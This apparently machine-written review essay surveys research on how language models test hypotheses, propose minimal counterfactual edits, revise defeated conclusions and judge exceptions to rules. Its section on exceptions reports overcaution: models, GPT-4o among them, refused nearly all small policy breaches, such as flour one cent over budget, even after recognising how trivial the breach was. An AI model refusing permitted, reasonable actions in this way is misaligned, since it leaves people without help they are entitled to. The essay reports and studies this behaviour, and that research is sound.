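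Scores on Wason's game are therefore indirect evidence about finding exceptions to norms. They mostly reflect whether a player tests cases that its current guess rules out, whereas exceptions to a norm are unusual cases that its wording covers. The habits of looking for these two kinds of cases may well go together, since both require going beyond familiar cases, but none of the experiments below tested that. Someone also told the players whether each case fit the rule, which a program can often do in mathematics but not for a norm.

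### Eleven models and hidden number rules

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted Wason's game for language models. Each of its 80 test games started from a set of numbers that fitted four different rules. For example, the numbers 97, 67, 37 are all prime, are all positive, include at least one prime, and never increase. Any of these could be the hidden rule. For 45 rounds, the model alternated between guessing the rule and testing a new set, and was told only whether each set fitted the rule. It succeeded if any of its guesses was right.

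To measure confirmation bias, the researchers had another model turn each guess into a short program that checked whether the next test fitted the guess. They divided the number of tests that broke the guess (negative tests) by the number that fitted it (positive tests), stopping the count at the first correct guess. Wason also compared people's reasons with their later sets, and he averaged over people instead of pooling all the tests, so his ratios can't be compared directly with the models'.

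The study tested eleven models, six with reasoning turned on and five without, counting three Qwen3 models once in each group. Success rates ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model used more positive tests than negative ones, with the ratio of negative to positive tests ranging from 0.14 to 0.72. GPT-4o succeeded in 11% of its games, but always with its opening guess, before it had tested anything.

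Models with higher ratios tended to succeed more often, both with and without reasoning, but the relationship was loose. Qwen3-14B without reasoning had the highest ratio but succeeded only 23% of the time. A negative test can show that a guess is wrong, but the model still has to think of a better one.

The ratio also counts some sensible tests as biased. For example, one hidden rule was that all three numbers end in 1. If a model guesses "all odd", its guess is too broad, and a positive test such as 3, 5, 7 would refute it. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge Klayman and Ha's point and reply that their hidden rules were generally broad. However, they did not record whether each guess was too narrow or too broad when the model tested it.

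### Two instructions borrowed from psychology

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed to help people with Wason's game. One, Dual-Goal, tells the player to find two rules, one for "DAX" sets, which fit the original hidden rule, and one for "MED" sets, which are all the others. According to Klayman and Ha, people given this version used even fewer negative tests than usual but solved the problem much more often. They treated DAX and MED as separate hypotheses and ran positive tests of each, and a positive test of MED is also a negative test of DAX.

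The other instruction, Think-in-Opposites, tells the player to pick one feature of an example, imagine a set that is opposite in that respect, and test whether it still conforms. If it does, the feature probably doesn't matter.

Together, the two instructions raised average success from 42% to 56% in the six models with reasoning on. The table gives the average success rate for each group.

| Models | No extra instruction | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
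|---|---|---|---|
| Six with reasoning on | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The effect also depended on the type of rule. With Dual-Goal, Gemini 2.5 Pro's successes rose from 6 to 14 out of 15 in games about positive and negative numbers, but fell from 13 to 8 out of 15 in games about odd and even numbers.

It is less clear that the instructions worked by producing more negative tests. Think-in-Opposites raised the success of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, from 50% to 59%, but its ratio barely changed (0.36 and 0.37). In a separate check, three models chose from a list of equally likely rules and could run only four tests. Think-in-Opposites more than doubled Qwen3-14B's ratio, from 0.87 to 1.91, but its success stayed at 79%. That version was easier, so there was less room to improve. Still, the instruction may help mainly by making a model change one feature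 at a time, so that the answer is easier to interpret.

If so, the instruction could suit norms quite well. In an ordinary loan, the lender is sane, the object is harmless and the owner has some use for it. Reversing the first condition gives Plato's example. That case is still a loan, so the instruction would generate unusual positive tests of the norm, even though it mostly led to more negative tests in the number game. Jhaveri and colleagues did not try it on norms.

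### Training a model to choose different tests

The Think-in-Opposites instruction helps only when it is in the prompt, so Jhaveri and colleagues also trained two of the Qwen3 models to choose tests the same way without it. They collected 72,000 tests that a model had chosen while following the instruction, along with its reasoning, and then trained a model to produce the same tests from the plain prompt. The training and evaluation games used different rules.

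Training on its own tests raised Qwen3-32B from 41% to 64%. The smaller Qwen3-8B rose from 21% to 35% in the same way, though this gain was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053). It did better with the larger model as its teacher, reaching 44% when trained on Qwen3-32B's ordinary tests and 59% when trained on tests chosen under Think-in-Opposites. A good part of the smaller model's improvement therefore came from the stronger teacher, and the Think-in-Opposites instruction added another 15 points.

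The researchers then checked whether the improvement carried over to other tasks. In the Blicket test, which developmental psychologists designed for children, the player puts objects on a machine to find out which of them switch it on, and whether it needs any, all or exactly one of them. Training on number games raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 57% to 77%. Qwen3-8B, trained on its own tests, improved only from 32% to 34%. The untrained Qwen3-32B reached 86% when given a version of Think-in-Opposites written for the Blicket test, a higher rate than training achieved.

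The other task was competition mathematics, with up to five more attempts after a wrong answer. The smaller model benefited, with its final score rising from 33% to 60% on problems from AIME 2025, an American competition, and from 30% to 40% on a harder set. The larger model's gains of seven and two points were too small to distinguish from chance.

Each model therefore improved clearly on only one of the two new tasks, so it is hard to say which skills carried over from training. In the mathematics task, the model also learns that its answer is wrong without having to look for evidence. Trying a new approach after learning of an error is useful, but it differs from choosing a test that could reveal one.

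### Hidden categories

*FalsifyBench* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces the numbers in the 2-4-6 task with words, partly because models have very likely read about the original. The player sees three examples, such as a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a tarsier, and has to work out the category the rule refers to, in this case animals. The researchers drew the examples from a smaller category, here vertebrates, so that the player's first guess would usually be too narrow. The player has 20 turns, and on each one either tests three new items or makes a guess. A separate run of the same model supplies the answers.

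GPT-5.2-Chat won one game in seven turns after starting with a thermoreceptor, a lateral line (a sense organ in fish) and a third eye. It wrongly guessed "sensory organs or sensory receptors", and later tested a heart, a kidney and a lung. All three fit the rule though none is a sensory organ, and the model then correctly guessed body parts.

Twelve models played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat won 75% and GPT-OSS-120B 68%, while the best model without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, won 41%. Bertolazzi and colleagues measured confirmation bias as the percentage of tests that the player intended as positive, judging from the hypothesis and reasons it gave. Models with a higher percentage tended to win fewer games (the rank correlation was −0.78). In a statistical model of all 1,200 games, the odds of winning were about a third lower for every ten-percentage-point increase in positive tests. Mistakes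 in the answers players received made no clear difference.

As Bertolazzi and colleagues say, the benchmark favours negative tests by design. Only a negative test can refute a hypothesis that is too narrow, and all but one of the models held such a hypothesis in more than half of their tests. GPT-OSS-20B refuted its own hypothesis in 59% of its tests, and Llama 4 Maverick did so in 18%. Refutations were much more common in models that used fewer positive tests.

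A game that GPT-5.2-Chat lost shows the opposite problem, which is the one that matters for norms. The hidden category was artefacts, and the examples were a relay, a primary coil and a solenoid. The model ran plenty of negative tests, nine out of fourteen. On turn 15 its hypothesis was "inanimate things", which is too broad, and it tested a cat, a dog and a bird. They failed, as any living thing would under either rule. The model then guessed "non-living things" and was wrong. Three stones would have refuted the hypothesis, because they are inanimate but are not artefacts. Like the friend's weapon, they would have been a positive test with an unusual case.

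GPT-5.2-Chat used positive tests 20% of the time in games it won and 50% in games it lost, but this doesn't show that the positive tests caused the losses. The lost games also had other problems. In 92% of them, the model proposed at least one hypothesis about the words themselves, such as how many syllables they had. A player that has run out of good ideas may also try a poor one and look for examples that fit it.

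### Does reasoning lead to better tests?

The two studies seem to disagree about reasoning models. Jhaveri and colleagues ran three Qwen3 models with reasoning off and then on. Success went up each time, but the share of negative tests went down. (The shares here are converted from the study's ratios.)

| Model | Success, reasoning off | Success, reasoning on | Negative tests, off | Negative tests, on |
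|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 26% | 13% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 42% | 16% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 33% | 12% |

In the word games, by contrast, the models without reasoning used negative tests 18 to 34% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-5.2-Chat and 61% for GPT-5-Mini. But reasoning alone did not ensure more wins. Two small reasoning models, GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, won 12% and 21% of their games, fewer than any of the models without reasoning.

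The Qwen3 comparison is better evidence about reasoning because it varies only reasoning. GPT-5.2-Chat and DeepSeek-V3.1 differ in many other ways that could affect how they choose tests. But the Qwen3 models are much weaker than GPT-5.2-Chat, and reasoning may improve the choice of tests only in models that are already strong. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro fit this idea. It was the most successful model in the number games, and about 40% of its tests were negative, the highest share of any model with reasoning on.

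Differences in measurement may also explain part of the disagreement. Jhaveri and colleagues counted a test as negative if it violated the model's guessed rule, whether or not the model intended it to. If a model guesses "all prime" and then tests 51, mistaking it for a prime, the test counts as negative. If reasoning prevents such slips, the share of negative tests will fall even if the model's strategy hasn't changed. Bertolazzi and colleagues classified tests by intention, so their measure should be less sensitive to these slips.

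### Informative tests and newer models

Counting positive and negative tests is a rough way to judge a search, since either kind can be uninformative. *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) instead measures how much each test should narrow down the possible rules. Players see pictures of coloured blocks, one that fits a hidden rule and one that doesn't, and propose new arrangements to test. The players included several programs built on vision-language models, including GPT-5.6 Terra. By this measure, their proposed arrangements were less informative than random ones. The programs won at most 36% of 28 games, while people won 73% on a subset of six.

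The rules of this game may have encouraged players to choose safe tests, because they could guess the rule only after correctly predicting the result of their latest test. An arrangement whose result is hard to predict is the most informative, but it is also the most likely to lose the player a chance to guess. People played under the same rules, so this can't fully explain the gap. The GPT models also ran with low reasoning effort, which may have hurt their performance.

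Someone checking a norm could usefully compare a model's test cases with randomly chosen ones. If the model proposes 50 loans, the tester could also draw 50 at random from real disputes and count the exceptions in each group. If the model's loans included no more exceptions than the random ones, the model would be adding little to the search, even if its cases looked varied.

Some newer models are much better at working out rules by experiment. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) tested players on 70 text games in which they had to discover both the rules and the goal. Claude Opus 5 won 50 of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18, but it won 69 when given a description of the rules, so its main difficulty was discovering them. At least one person beat each game on the first attempt. The researchers did not classify the players' experiments as positive or negative, so Claude Opus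 5's lead could come from choosing better tests, thinking of better hypotheses, or both.

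## Finding a small change that reverses a verdict

One way to find an exception to a norm is to take an ordinary case it covers and look for the smallest change that would reverse the verdict. That change also shows which fact the verdict depended on. Most researchers who have tried this with language models have used the model's own answer as the verdict to reverse. Models could usually reverse their answers when there was no limit on how much they could change, but they mostly missed the smallest change on tasks where researchers could identify it.

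### Too little, too much and enough

A counterfactual edit is a changed version of a case, written to get a different verdict. It is valid if the verdict does flip, and minimal if no smaller edit would have flipped it. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, define the ideal edit of a case x as the x′ that makes

d(x, x′) as small as possible, subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

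where f gives the verdict on a case and d measures how much two cases differ.

Suppose Sam has borrowed a ladder from a neighbour. The neighbour is sober and wants it back to clean the gutters, but Sam keeps it, which is wrong by default.

| Edit | Is Sam still wrong? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbour has had one beer | Yes | Too small |
| The neighbour is very drunk, has a broken leg and wants to go up in a thunderstorm | No | Too large |
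| The neighbour is very drunk | No | Succeeds |

The second edit is valid, but a reader can't tell which of its facts excuses Sam. The third isolates one.

A small edit can reverse the verdict without creating an exception. Changing "keeps it" to "returns it" alters one word, but it reverses the verdict only because Sam now follows the norm. To create an exception, the edit must also leave Sam acting against a norm whose wording still applies.

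### Looking for the nearest flip

To check that an edit is the smallest one that changes a model's answer, a researcher has to know that no smaller edit would change it, and ordinary text allows too many edits to try. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) therefore used three tasks with fewer than 2,000 possible cases each. Seven models predicted whether a person earned over $50,000 (from age and education), whether a house cost over $1.5 million (from its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors), and whether a patient had heart disease (from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol). The researchers collected each model's answer to every case, so they could look up the result of any edit. An edit only had to change the model's own answer, so the predictions didn't have to be accurate.

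The size of an edit was the average change across features, with each change divided by that feature's range. On this measure, removing a bedroom from a house is as big a change as removing 2,375 square feet.

After answering, each model revised the case to try to reverse its answer. The researchers either set no limit on the change or asked for the smallest one that would work, and explained how they measured size. The table shows the percentage of edits that reversed the answer, both as an average over the seven models and for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025.

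| Task | Average, any edit | Average, smallest edit | o3, any edit | o3, smallest edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97 | 36 | 100 | 50 |
| House prices | 96 | 20 | 100 | 40 |
| Heart disease | 98 | 27 | 100 | 32 |

When the size of the edit wasn't limited, the models often changed much more than they needed to. When o3 had to edit a house so that its value rose above $1.5 million, 46% of the time it returned the largest house the task allowed. When asked for the smallest edit, models usually changed too little to reverse the answer. A model that aimed at the boundary and was equally likely to land on either side would reverse its answer about half the time. Four of the seven models matched or exceeded roughly that rate on the income task, but none did on the other two tasks, so most of the models consistently made edits that were too small.

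Mayne and colleagues ruled out unstable answers as the cause of the failures, at least for Llama 3.3 70B on the income task, where 91% of its failed edits still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. They also ruled out arithmetic, since the reasoning models could compare distances almost perfectly. But 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning discussed what makes houses expensive and never explicitly considered what the model would answer. Telling the model to predict its own answer for at least five candidate edits raised its success rate on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%. The researchers point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would answer in a separate conversation.

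### Checking the flip in a new conversation

The model has to judge the edited case in a new conversation, because the old one contains the answer that the edit is supposed to produce. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) measured the difference this makes by scoring edits with and without the earlier conversation, using seven open models on six datasets.

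In one example, a Llama model solved a school problem about the weight of a box of sweets. Jelly beans bring the box to 2 pounds, brownies triple the weight, another 2 pounds of jelly beans go in, and gummy worms double the total. If the first weight is w pounds, the final weight is 2(3w + 2) pounds. The model correctly answered 16. When asked to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, it changed the first weight to 3 pounds. That makes the right answer 22, but the model answered 26 when it solved the revised problem in a new conversation. A first weight of 3.5 pounds would have made the right answer 25.

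On a sample of 250 such problems, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model's edits produced the target answer 0% of the time in a new conversation and 86% of the time in the original one. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 6% and 85%. In the original conversation, the models were presumably repeating the number they had just been asked for. The original conversation can also lower the score. On yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant someone a loan, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model flipped its answer 90% of the time in a new conversation and 77% of the time in the original one.

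If someone asks a chatbot for an exception and then asks in the same chat whether it really is one, the second answer deserves little weight. It would be better to describe the edited case in a new chat without mentioning the expected verdict.

Of the six datasets, the yes-or-no decisions are the closest to moral verdicts, and five of the seven models reversed their decisions at least 84% of the time. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also asked the models to list the phrases behind their answer and then change only those phrases, as little as possible. The success rate fell for all seven models, including from 90% to 47% for the large Llama model. This resembles the result for house prices, but the new instructions changed two things at once, the dataset had only 70 scenarios, and on the other datasets the instructions sometimes raised the success rate and sometimes lowered it.

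### Film reviews and human-marked evidence

Larger models are much better at this when the input is ordinary prose. Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The models had to edit film reviews to reverse their sentiment, and edit short passages to change whether they supported a statement. Every prompt asked for minimal edits. The share of edits that flipped the model's answer rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. With the basic prompt, the smallest Llama model succeeded on 3% of the reviews, the largest Llama model on 82%, and the largest Qwen model on 94%.

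These rates seem to conflict with the failures on house prices because "minimal" means something different here. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text survived, and did not look for the smallest change in meaning that would reverse the verdict. Replacing "dull" with "gripping" changes one word but may make a review much more positive than a reversed verdict requires, and no single word has a comparable effect for a house.

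Some exceptions to norms depend on a single fact, while others are a question of degree. A borrower needn't return what he borrowed if the lender has gone mad, and that fact takes only a few words to state. It is harder to say how poor a relative must be before they needn't help with a funeral. I expect a model to have more trouble with exceptions of this second kind, though none of these experiments tested it.

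The datasets also mark the phrases that people considered evidence for the right answer. Kalyvas and colleagues used these marks to score how well each edit was aimed:

changes inside the marked phrases / all changes

If a model makes ten changes and six are inside marked phrases, the score is 0.6. Averaged over the prompts, the smallest models scored between 0.26 and 0.34 and the largest between 0.50 and 0.59. Larger models were better at changing what people thought mattered, although up to half of their changes were still outside the marked phrases.

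Asking a model to name the decisive words before editing produced the best-targeted edits in 15 of 20 comparisons. It also produced the edits closest to the original in 15 of 20. But an edit can look well chosen to a human reader and still leave the model's answer unchanged. This method didn't reliably reverse more verdicts, and for the three largest Qwen models it reversed fewer than the basic prompt on both tasks.

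### The model's verdict and the right verdict

These three studies test whether a model can predict its own verdicts. This ability is related to knowing when a norm fails, because an edit that flipped a reliable model's moral verdict would usually be worth a reviewer's attention. But a model can change its verdict after a morally irrelevant edit or fail to change it after a relevant one.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum and rewrote them without altering the underlying conflict. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged who was at fault. Changing the point of view or the style of narration flipped 24.3% of the verdicts. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, flipped 7.5%, which is within the range of how often the models disagreed with themselves about identical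 text. A search that counted every flip as a discovery would list being described in the third person among the exceptions.

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports the opposite failure. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues made small changes to the wording of moral scenarios that greatly changed their meaning. People and GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, rated each version, using negative numbers for immoral acts.

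| Original | Edited | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him | … to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closed the lift door on an elderly neighbour | … on an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |

Changing one letter gave the act an innocent purpose. People noticed the difference, but GPT-4o-mini's rating barely changed. If the model had searched for exceptions by looking for changes that flipped its own ratings, it would have discarded this one.

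A reversed verdict can also show that a model isn't following the norm it cites. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma about a car that would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The swap doesn't create an exception to the principle, because it doesn't make active measures more acceptable.

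That explanation was unusually bad. Across 18 models, other models made 11% to 37% fewer errors in predicting a model's answers to similar cases when they read its explanation. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer.

Models can learn to predict their own behaviour better. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained two Qwen models to say whether a given change to a prompt would alter their response. Both improved on new cases, including moral dilemmas in which the user had added an opinion and the model had to predict whether removing it would change the verdict. But in a separate test, a model trained on data about another model's behaviour predicted that model as well as it predicted itself, so the improvement need not come from special access to its own workings.

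Karvonen and colleagues note that anyone who can run the model can try the edited prompt. A model that predicts its own verdicts poorly therefore mostly just adds extra runs for someone reviewing a norm. It matters more whether the model proposes edits worth trying, and whether anyone can tell a justified reversal from an arbitrary one.

### Asking for the missing fact

It can be easier to work out what kind of fact would matter before choosing a particular fact. In *ClarifyDelphi*, Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022) trained a model to generate questions about briefly described acts. If someone says they took a neighbour's car, for example, whether they asked first affects the verdict, but the car's colour doesn't. The opposites prompt from the number games is also used to find a feature that matters, but it starts from features already in an example, whereas ClarifyDelphi's questions are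 about features missing from the description.

The training relied on Delphi, an earlier model that had learnt from people's moral judgments and gives probabilities that an act is bad, OK or good. For each question, another model invented one answer that would weaken the default judgment and one that would strengthen it. The system combined each answer with the original description, and Delphi judged both versions. The reward for the question was

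r = JSD(P_w ‖ P_s)

where P_w and P_s are Delphi's probabilities for the weakened and strengthened versions. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. With M as the average of the two sets, it is

JSD(P_w ‖ P_s) = ½ KL(P_w ‖ M) + ½ KL(P_s ‖ M)

The example below is offering someone a cup of coffee. The questions and the first two answers come from the paper, but the other answers and all the probabilities are invented.

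| Question | Answer | Bad | OK | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who did you offer it to? | A toddler | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Who did you offer it to? | A colleague | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| When did you offer it? | In the evening | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| When did you offer it? | In the morning | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

Using logarithms to base 2, "who" earns a reward of 0.60 and "when" earns 0.01, so training makes questions like the first more likely.

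Pyatkin and colleagues tested the system on 500 situations. Crowd workers first judged the act, then said whether they could think of an answer to the question that would change their minds, and whether they could think of one that would make them more certain. The scores run from 0 to 1.

| Source of the question | Would change their minds | Would make them more certain | Could think of both |
|---|---|---|---|
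| ClarifyDelphi | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| A "why" question every time | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| The highest-reward question out of 14 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| The question model before reward training | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

The reward training clearly helped, though asking "why" came second overall and needs no reward. With every system, people found it easier to think of a supporting answer than an overturning one. δ-NLI has a similar gap, but here the overturning answer had to reverse a judgment, while the supporting one only had to add some confidence.

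The highest-reward question out of 14 flipped Delphi's verdict 33% of the time, compared with 25% for ClarifyDelphi's questions, but people rated the highest-reward questions lower. Selecting more strongly for questions that flip a model's verdict therefore produced questions that were less useful for changing a person's verdict.

The reward also depends on which answers the answering model can generate. If it never produces an answer that mentions a toddler, "Who did you offer it to?" may not receive a higher reward than "When did you offer it?". After training, however, a person answers the questions and can supply a fact that neither model would have generated.

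## Recognising an exception without acting on it

Once a model has a fact that defeats a default conclusion, it still has to revise that conclusion, and several recent models did this poorly. The size of the problem is less certain, because the most striking scores depend partly on whether an answer of "unknown" counts as a revision.

### One update at a time

*DERELAB* generates conversations about invented things, so a model can't answer from memory. A simplified conversation might begin with three statements: tools are generally heavy, heavy things generally sink, and a Zibber is a tool. The question for the model is whether the Zibber sinks. (The real chains have 5 to 20 links.) Updates then arrive one by one. Some support the conclusion, some are irrelevant, and some defeat it, for example by stating that the Zibber isn't heavy.

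After each update, the model answers "yes", "no" or "unknown", then classifies the update as strengthening the conclusion, weakening it or having no effect. It can output only the answer word. A program computes the correct answers by tracing which rules still apply.

To measure bias, the researchers took the updates that arrived when the model's last answer had been "yes", and calculated

bias gap = accuracy after supporting updates − accuracy after defeating updates

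The table covers five of the nine models, and all its figures are percentages except the gap. The researchers tested one of these models, Qwen3-32B, with reasoning off and then on.

| Model | Right after support | Right after defeat | Gap | Called the defeating update weakening | Ended on its first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0 | 3.5 | 0.94 | 64.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 97.6 | 30.7 | 0.67 | 80.3 | 48.3 |
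| GPT-5-mini | 87.1 | 20.3 | 0.67 | 95.4 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.7 | 14.9 | 0.55 | 85.1 | 18.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.4 | 90.7 | 0.09 | 97.0 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 88.1 | 87.3 | 0.01 | 70.8 | 3.2 |

The last column covers questions whose correct answer changed between the start and the end. It shows how often the model ended with its initial answer, which was wrong by then.

GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.1 70B look like the clearest cases of a model that recognises a defeater and ignores it, but Llama's recognition is doubtful. When a conclusion had already been defeated, a further negative-sounding update made no difference to it, yet Llama called 84% of such updates weakening. That is almost the same as its rate for real defeaters, so it was probably reacting to negative wording. Qwen3-32B with reasoning off did much the same (79% and 80%). GPT-5-mini made this mistake only 7%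 of the time, so it could tell which updates mattered.

### "No" or "unknown"

After a defeating update, "no" counted as the correct answer. But if we learn that the Zibber isn't heavy, we lose the reason to think it sinks, and it may still sink, because plenty of light things do. In Pollock's terms, the update undercuts the conclusion without rebutting it, so "unknown" is a good answer to "Does the Zibber sink?" "No" is better only if the question is whether the information supports the conclusion. The test mixed these two questions, because its instructions were about support while the hypothesis was a question about the object.

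The published results don't separate wrong answers of "yes" from wrong answers of "unknown", but the last column of the table helps distinguish them. GPT-5-mini ended on its first answer in only 2% of the cases where it should have changed, so it can't have been repeating "yes" every time. Most of its wrong answers were probably "unknown". Moving from "yes" to "unknown" is a revision, which is consistent with calling the update weakening. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-32B with reasoning off ended on their first answer more than 40% of the time, which is much better evidence that they stuck to a defeated conclusion.

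*DERELAB*'s other conversations suggest the same thing. In these, a property passes down from a category to its members unless something blocks it, and models were instructed to answer "no" if it was blocked for the object in question. GPT-5-mini was then right after 99.7% of defeating updates and GPT-5.1 after 71.2%. *DERELAB* attributes the improvement to simpler updates, which may be part of the reason, but the instructions also settled the point that the other set left open. GPT-5.1 still had a gap of 0.25, so the scoring doesn't explain everything.

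There was no human comparison either. Some people would presumably answer "unknown" and others would stick with "yes", but nobody has measured the proportions. The gap of 0.94 therefore shows that GPT-5.1 handled the two kinds of update very differently, but not that it was more biased than a person would be on the same test.

### Asking about the effect first

In the standard order, a model gave its new conclusion before it labelled the update. A model that had just changed its answer from "yes" to "no" could use that change to label the update as weakening. To check for this, the researchers reversed the order of the questions for six models, but not for GPT-5.1 or GPT-5-mini.

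Labelling got much worse. The share of defeating updates that Gemma 4 31B labelled as weakening fell from 97% to 26%, and the share for Qwen3-32B with reasoning off fell from 80% to 41%. The researchers conclude that the original scores overstated how well these models understood an update when they gave their answer. But the models also got worse at labelling supporting updates (Gemma fell from 46% to 11%), so the effect question seems to be harder in general when it comes first.

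Asking the models to consider an update's effect before answering didn't help them revise. The bias gap stayed about the same for Gemma 4 31B and grew for the other five models. Qwen3-32B's gap rose from 0.67 to 0.82, and a second Gemma model went from no gap to one of 0.26. The models mostly got the label wrong, so this doesn't test whether a correct label would help.

Reasoning helped far more, at least in Qwen3-32B, the one model tested with and without it. It raised the model's accuracy after defeating updates from 31% to 87%, but lowered its accuracy after supporting updates by about ten points. A model that has to reply in one word cannot work through a chain of 20 rules step by step, and may repeat its last answer when it loses track. This failure could explain part of the apparent bias. In the number games, the same model chose fewer tests that went against its own guess when reasoning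 was on, so reasoning can improve revision without improving the search for evidence that would require it.

### A cent over the limit

A program can work out the answer in the Zibber's case, but at work someone usually has to judge whether a fact is a good enough reason to depart from an instruction. DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, put ten such decisions to 303 people in the United States and to 13 models released in 2024 and 2025. Each decision had a policy and six versions that broke it to different degrees. In one decision, a friend baking a birthday cake asks you to buy flour for no more than $10, but the cheapest flour costs between $10.01 and $25, depending on the version.

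Most people made an exception when the breach was small or the reason was good.

| Case | People who made an exception |
|---|---|
| Flour costs $10.01 and the limit is $10 | 92.3% |
| Running a red light on an empty road to help someone who has fainted | 83.3% |
| Food stamps today for a family $1 over the income limit | 79.1% |
| Pizza delivery 0.01 miles outside the permitted area | 59.6% |

The models refused almost everything. With each developer's models pooled, people refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models on all 60 versions, than Claude models on 58, than Llama models on 55 and than Gemini models on 48.

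The models' explanations show that they had recognised the relevant fact. GPT-4o acknowledged that the flour was only one cent over budget, but still refused to buy it, saying that keeping to the budget would respect the friend's wishes. Telling it to use a particular ethical theory mostly changed the wording of the refusal. When told to reason as a consequentialist, it cited the risk of upsetting the friend, and when asked to consider virtues, it called the extra cent a minor breach of integrity. Prompting GPT-4o-mini to write out moral reasoning steps only slightly reduced the average gap between its refusal rates and people's, from 45.3 percentage points to 40.6.

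Refusing isn't always a mistake. The participants had no job to lose, and they had to answer yes or no, so they couldn't ring the friend to ask. DiSorbo and colleagues accept that strictness may be better where exceptions have legal consequences, and that professionals might keep closer to a policy than the public does. A more telling result than the refusals themselves is how little they varied with the size of the breach. People refused more often as the breach grew, up to 90.6% for a delivery 15 miles outside the area. If a model treats $10.01 like $25, it misses the small size of the breach that makes the exception reasonable.

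### Training on answers and on reasons

DiSorbo and colleagues then trained two of the models on either the participants' yes-or-no answers alone or the answers with their explanations. A typical explanation was only about 18 words long. The table shows the average distance from people's refusal rates, in percentage points. The last column is for models trained with explanations and tested on situations that were not in their training.

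| Model | No training | Answers only | With explanations | New situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.6 | 29.3 | 15.9 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4 | 16.2 | 21.9 | 15.8 |

All of the training brought the models closer to people. Only GPT-4o's results support the researchers' emphasis on explanations, and its training on explanations is hard to compare with its training on bare answers. OpenAI's system rejected many of the training sets, apparently because of their content, so GPT-4o was trained on answers for four situations, with 303 examples each, and on explanations for five, with 50 each. Gemini was trained on 303 examples of both kinds in all ten situations, and the bare answers worked slightly better.

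A model could also come to match people better just by refusing less often, without getting better at telling a good exception from a bad one. To test this, the researchers shuffled the order of the six versions and compared the models with people again. The models matched people better in the true order than in shuffled orders, so they had learnt something about how much a breach matters. The ten situations give little evidence of whether the same training would make a model laxer about safety rules.

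Khan (2025), in *From Literal to Liberal*, tried to get a similar improvement without training. Khan's prompt tells the model to separate the user's goal from the rule, decide whether the rule is a hard constraint or a soft guideline, compare the harm of keeping it with the harm of breaking it, and then choose. With this prompt, GPT-4o gave the answer Khan wanted in 19 of 20 scenarios, compared with 16 when asked a plain question and 15 when told to think step by step.

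A difference of three scenarios could easily be chance, and Khan had decided in advance which answers were right. The one failure was a refusal to switch off a smoke detector for 15 minutes of maintenance, which Khan afterwards defended as the safer choice. The plain prompt's score of 16 out of 20 is far from the near-uniform refusals that DiSorbo and colleagues found with the same model, so how rigid a model appears depends heavily on the scenarios. Still, the stepwise prompt takes very little effort to try, and its second step directs the model to the question that GPT-4o skipped when it refused the flour.

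### Judging a breach and deciding what to do

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, found that models recognise a rule's purpose as well as its wording, although the refusals might suggest otherwise. In one of their stories, a restaurant bans dogs to stop noisy pets disturbing customers. Bringing in a noisy dog violates both the wording and the purpose. A well-behaved service dog violates only the wording, and a squawking parrot only the purpose.

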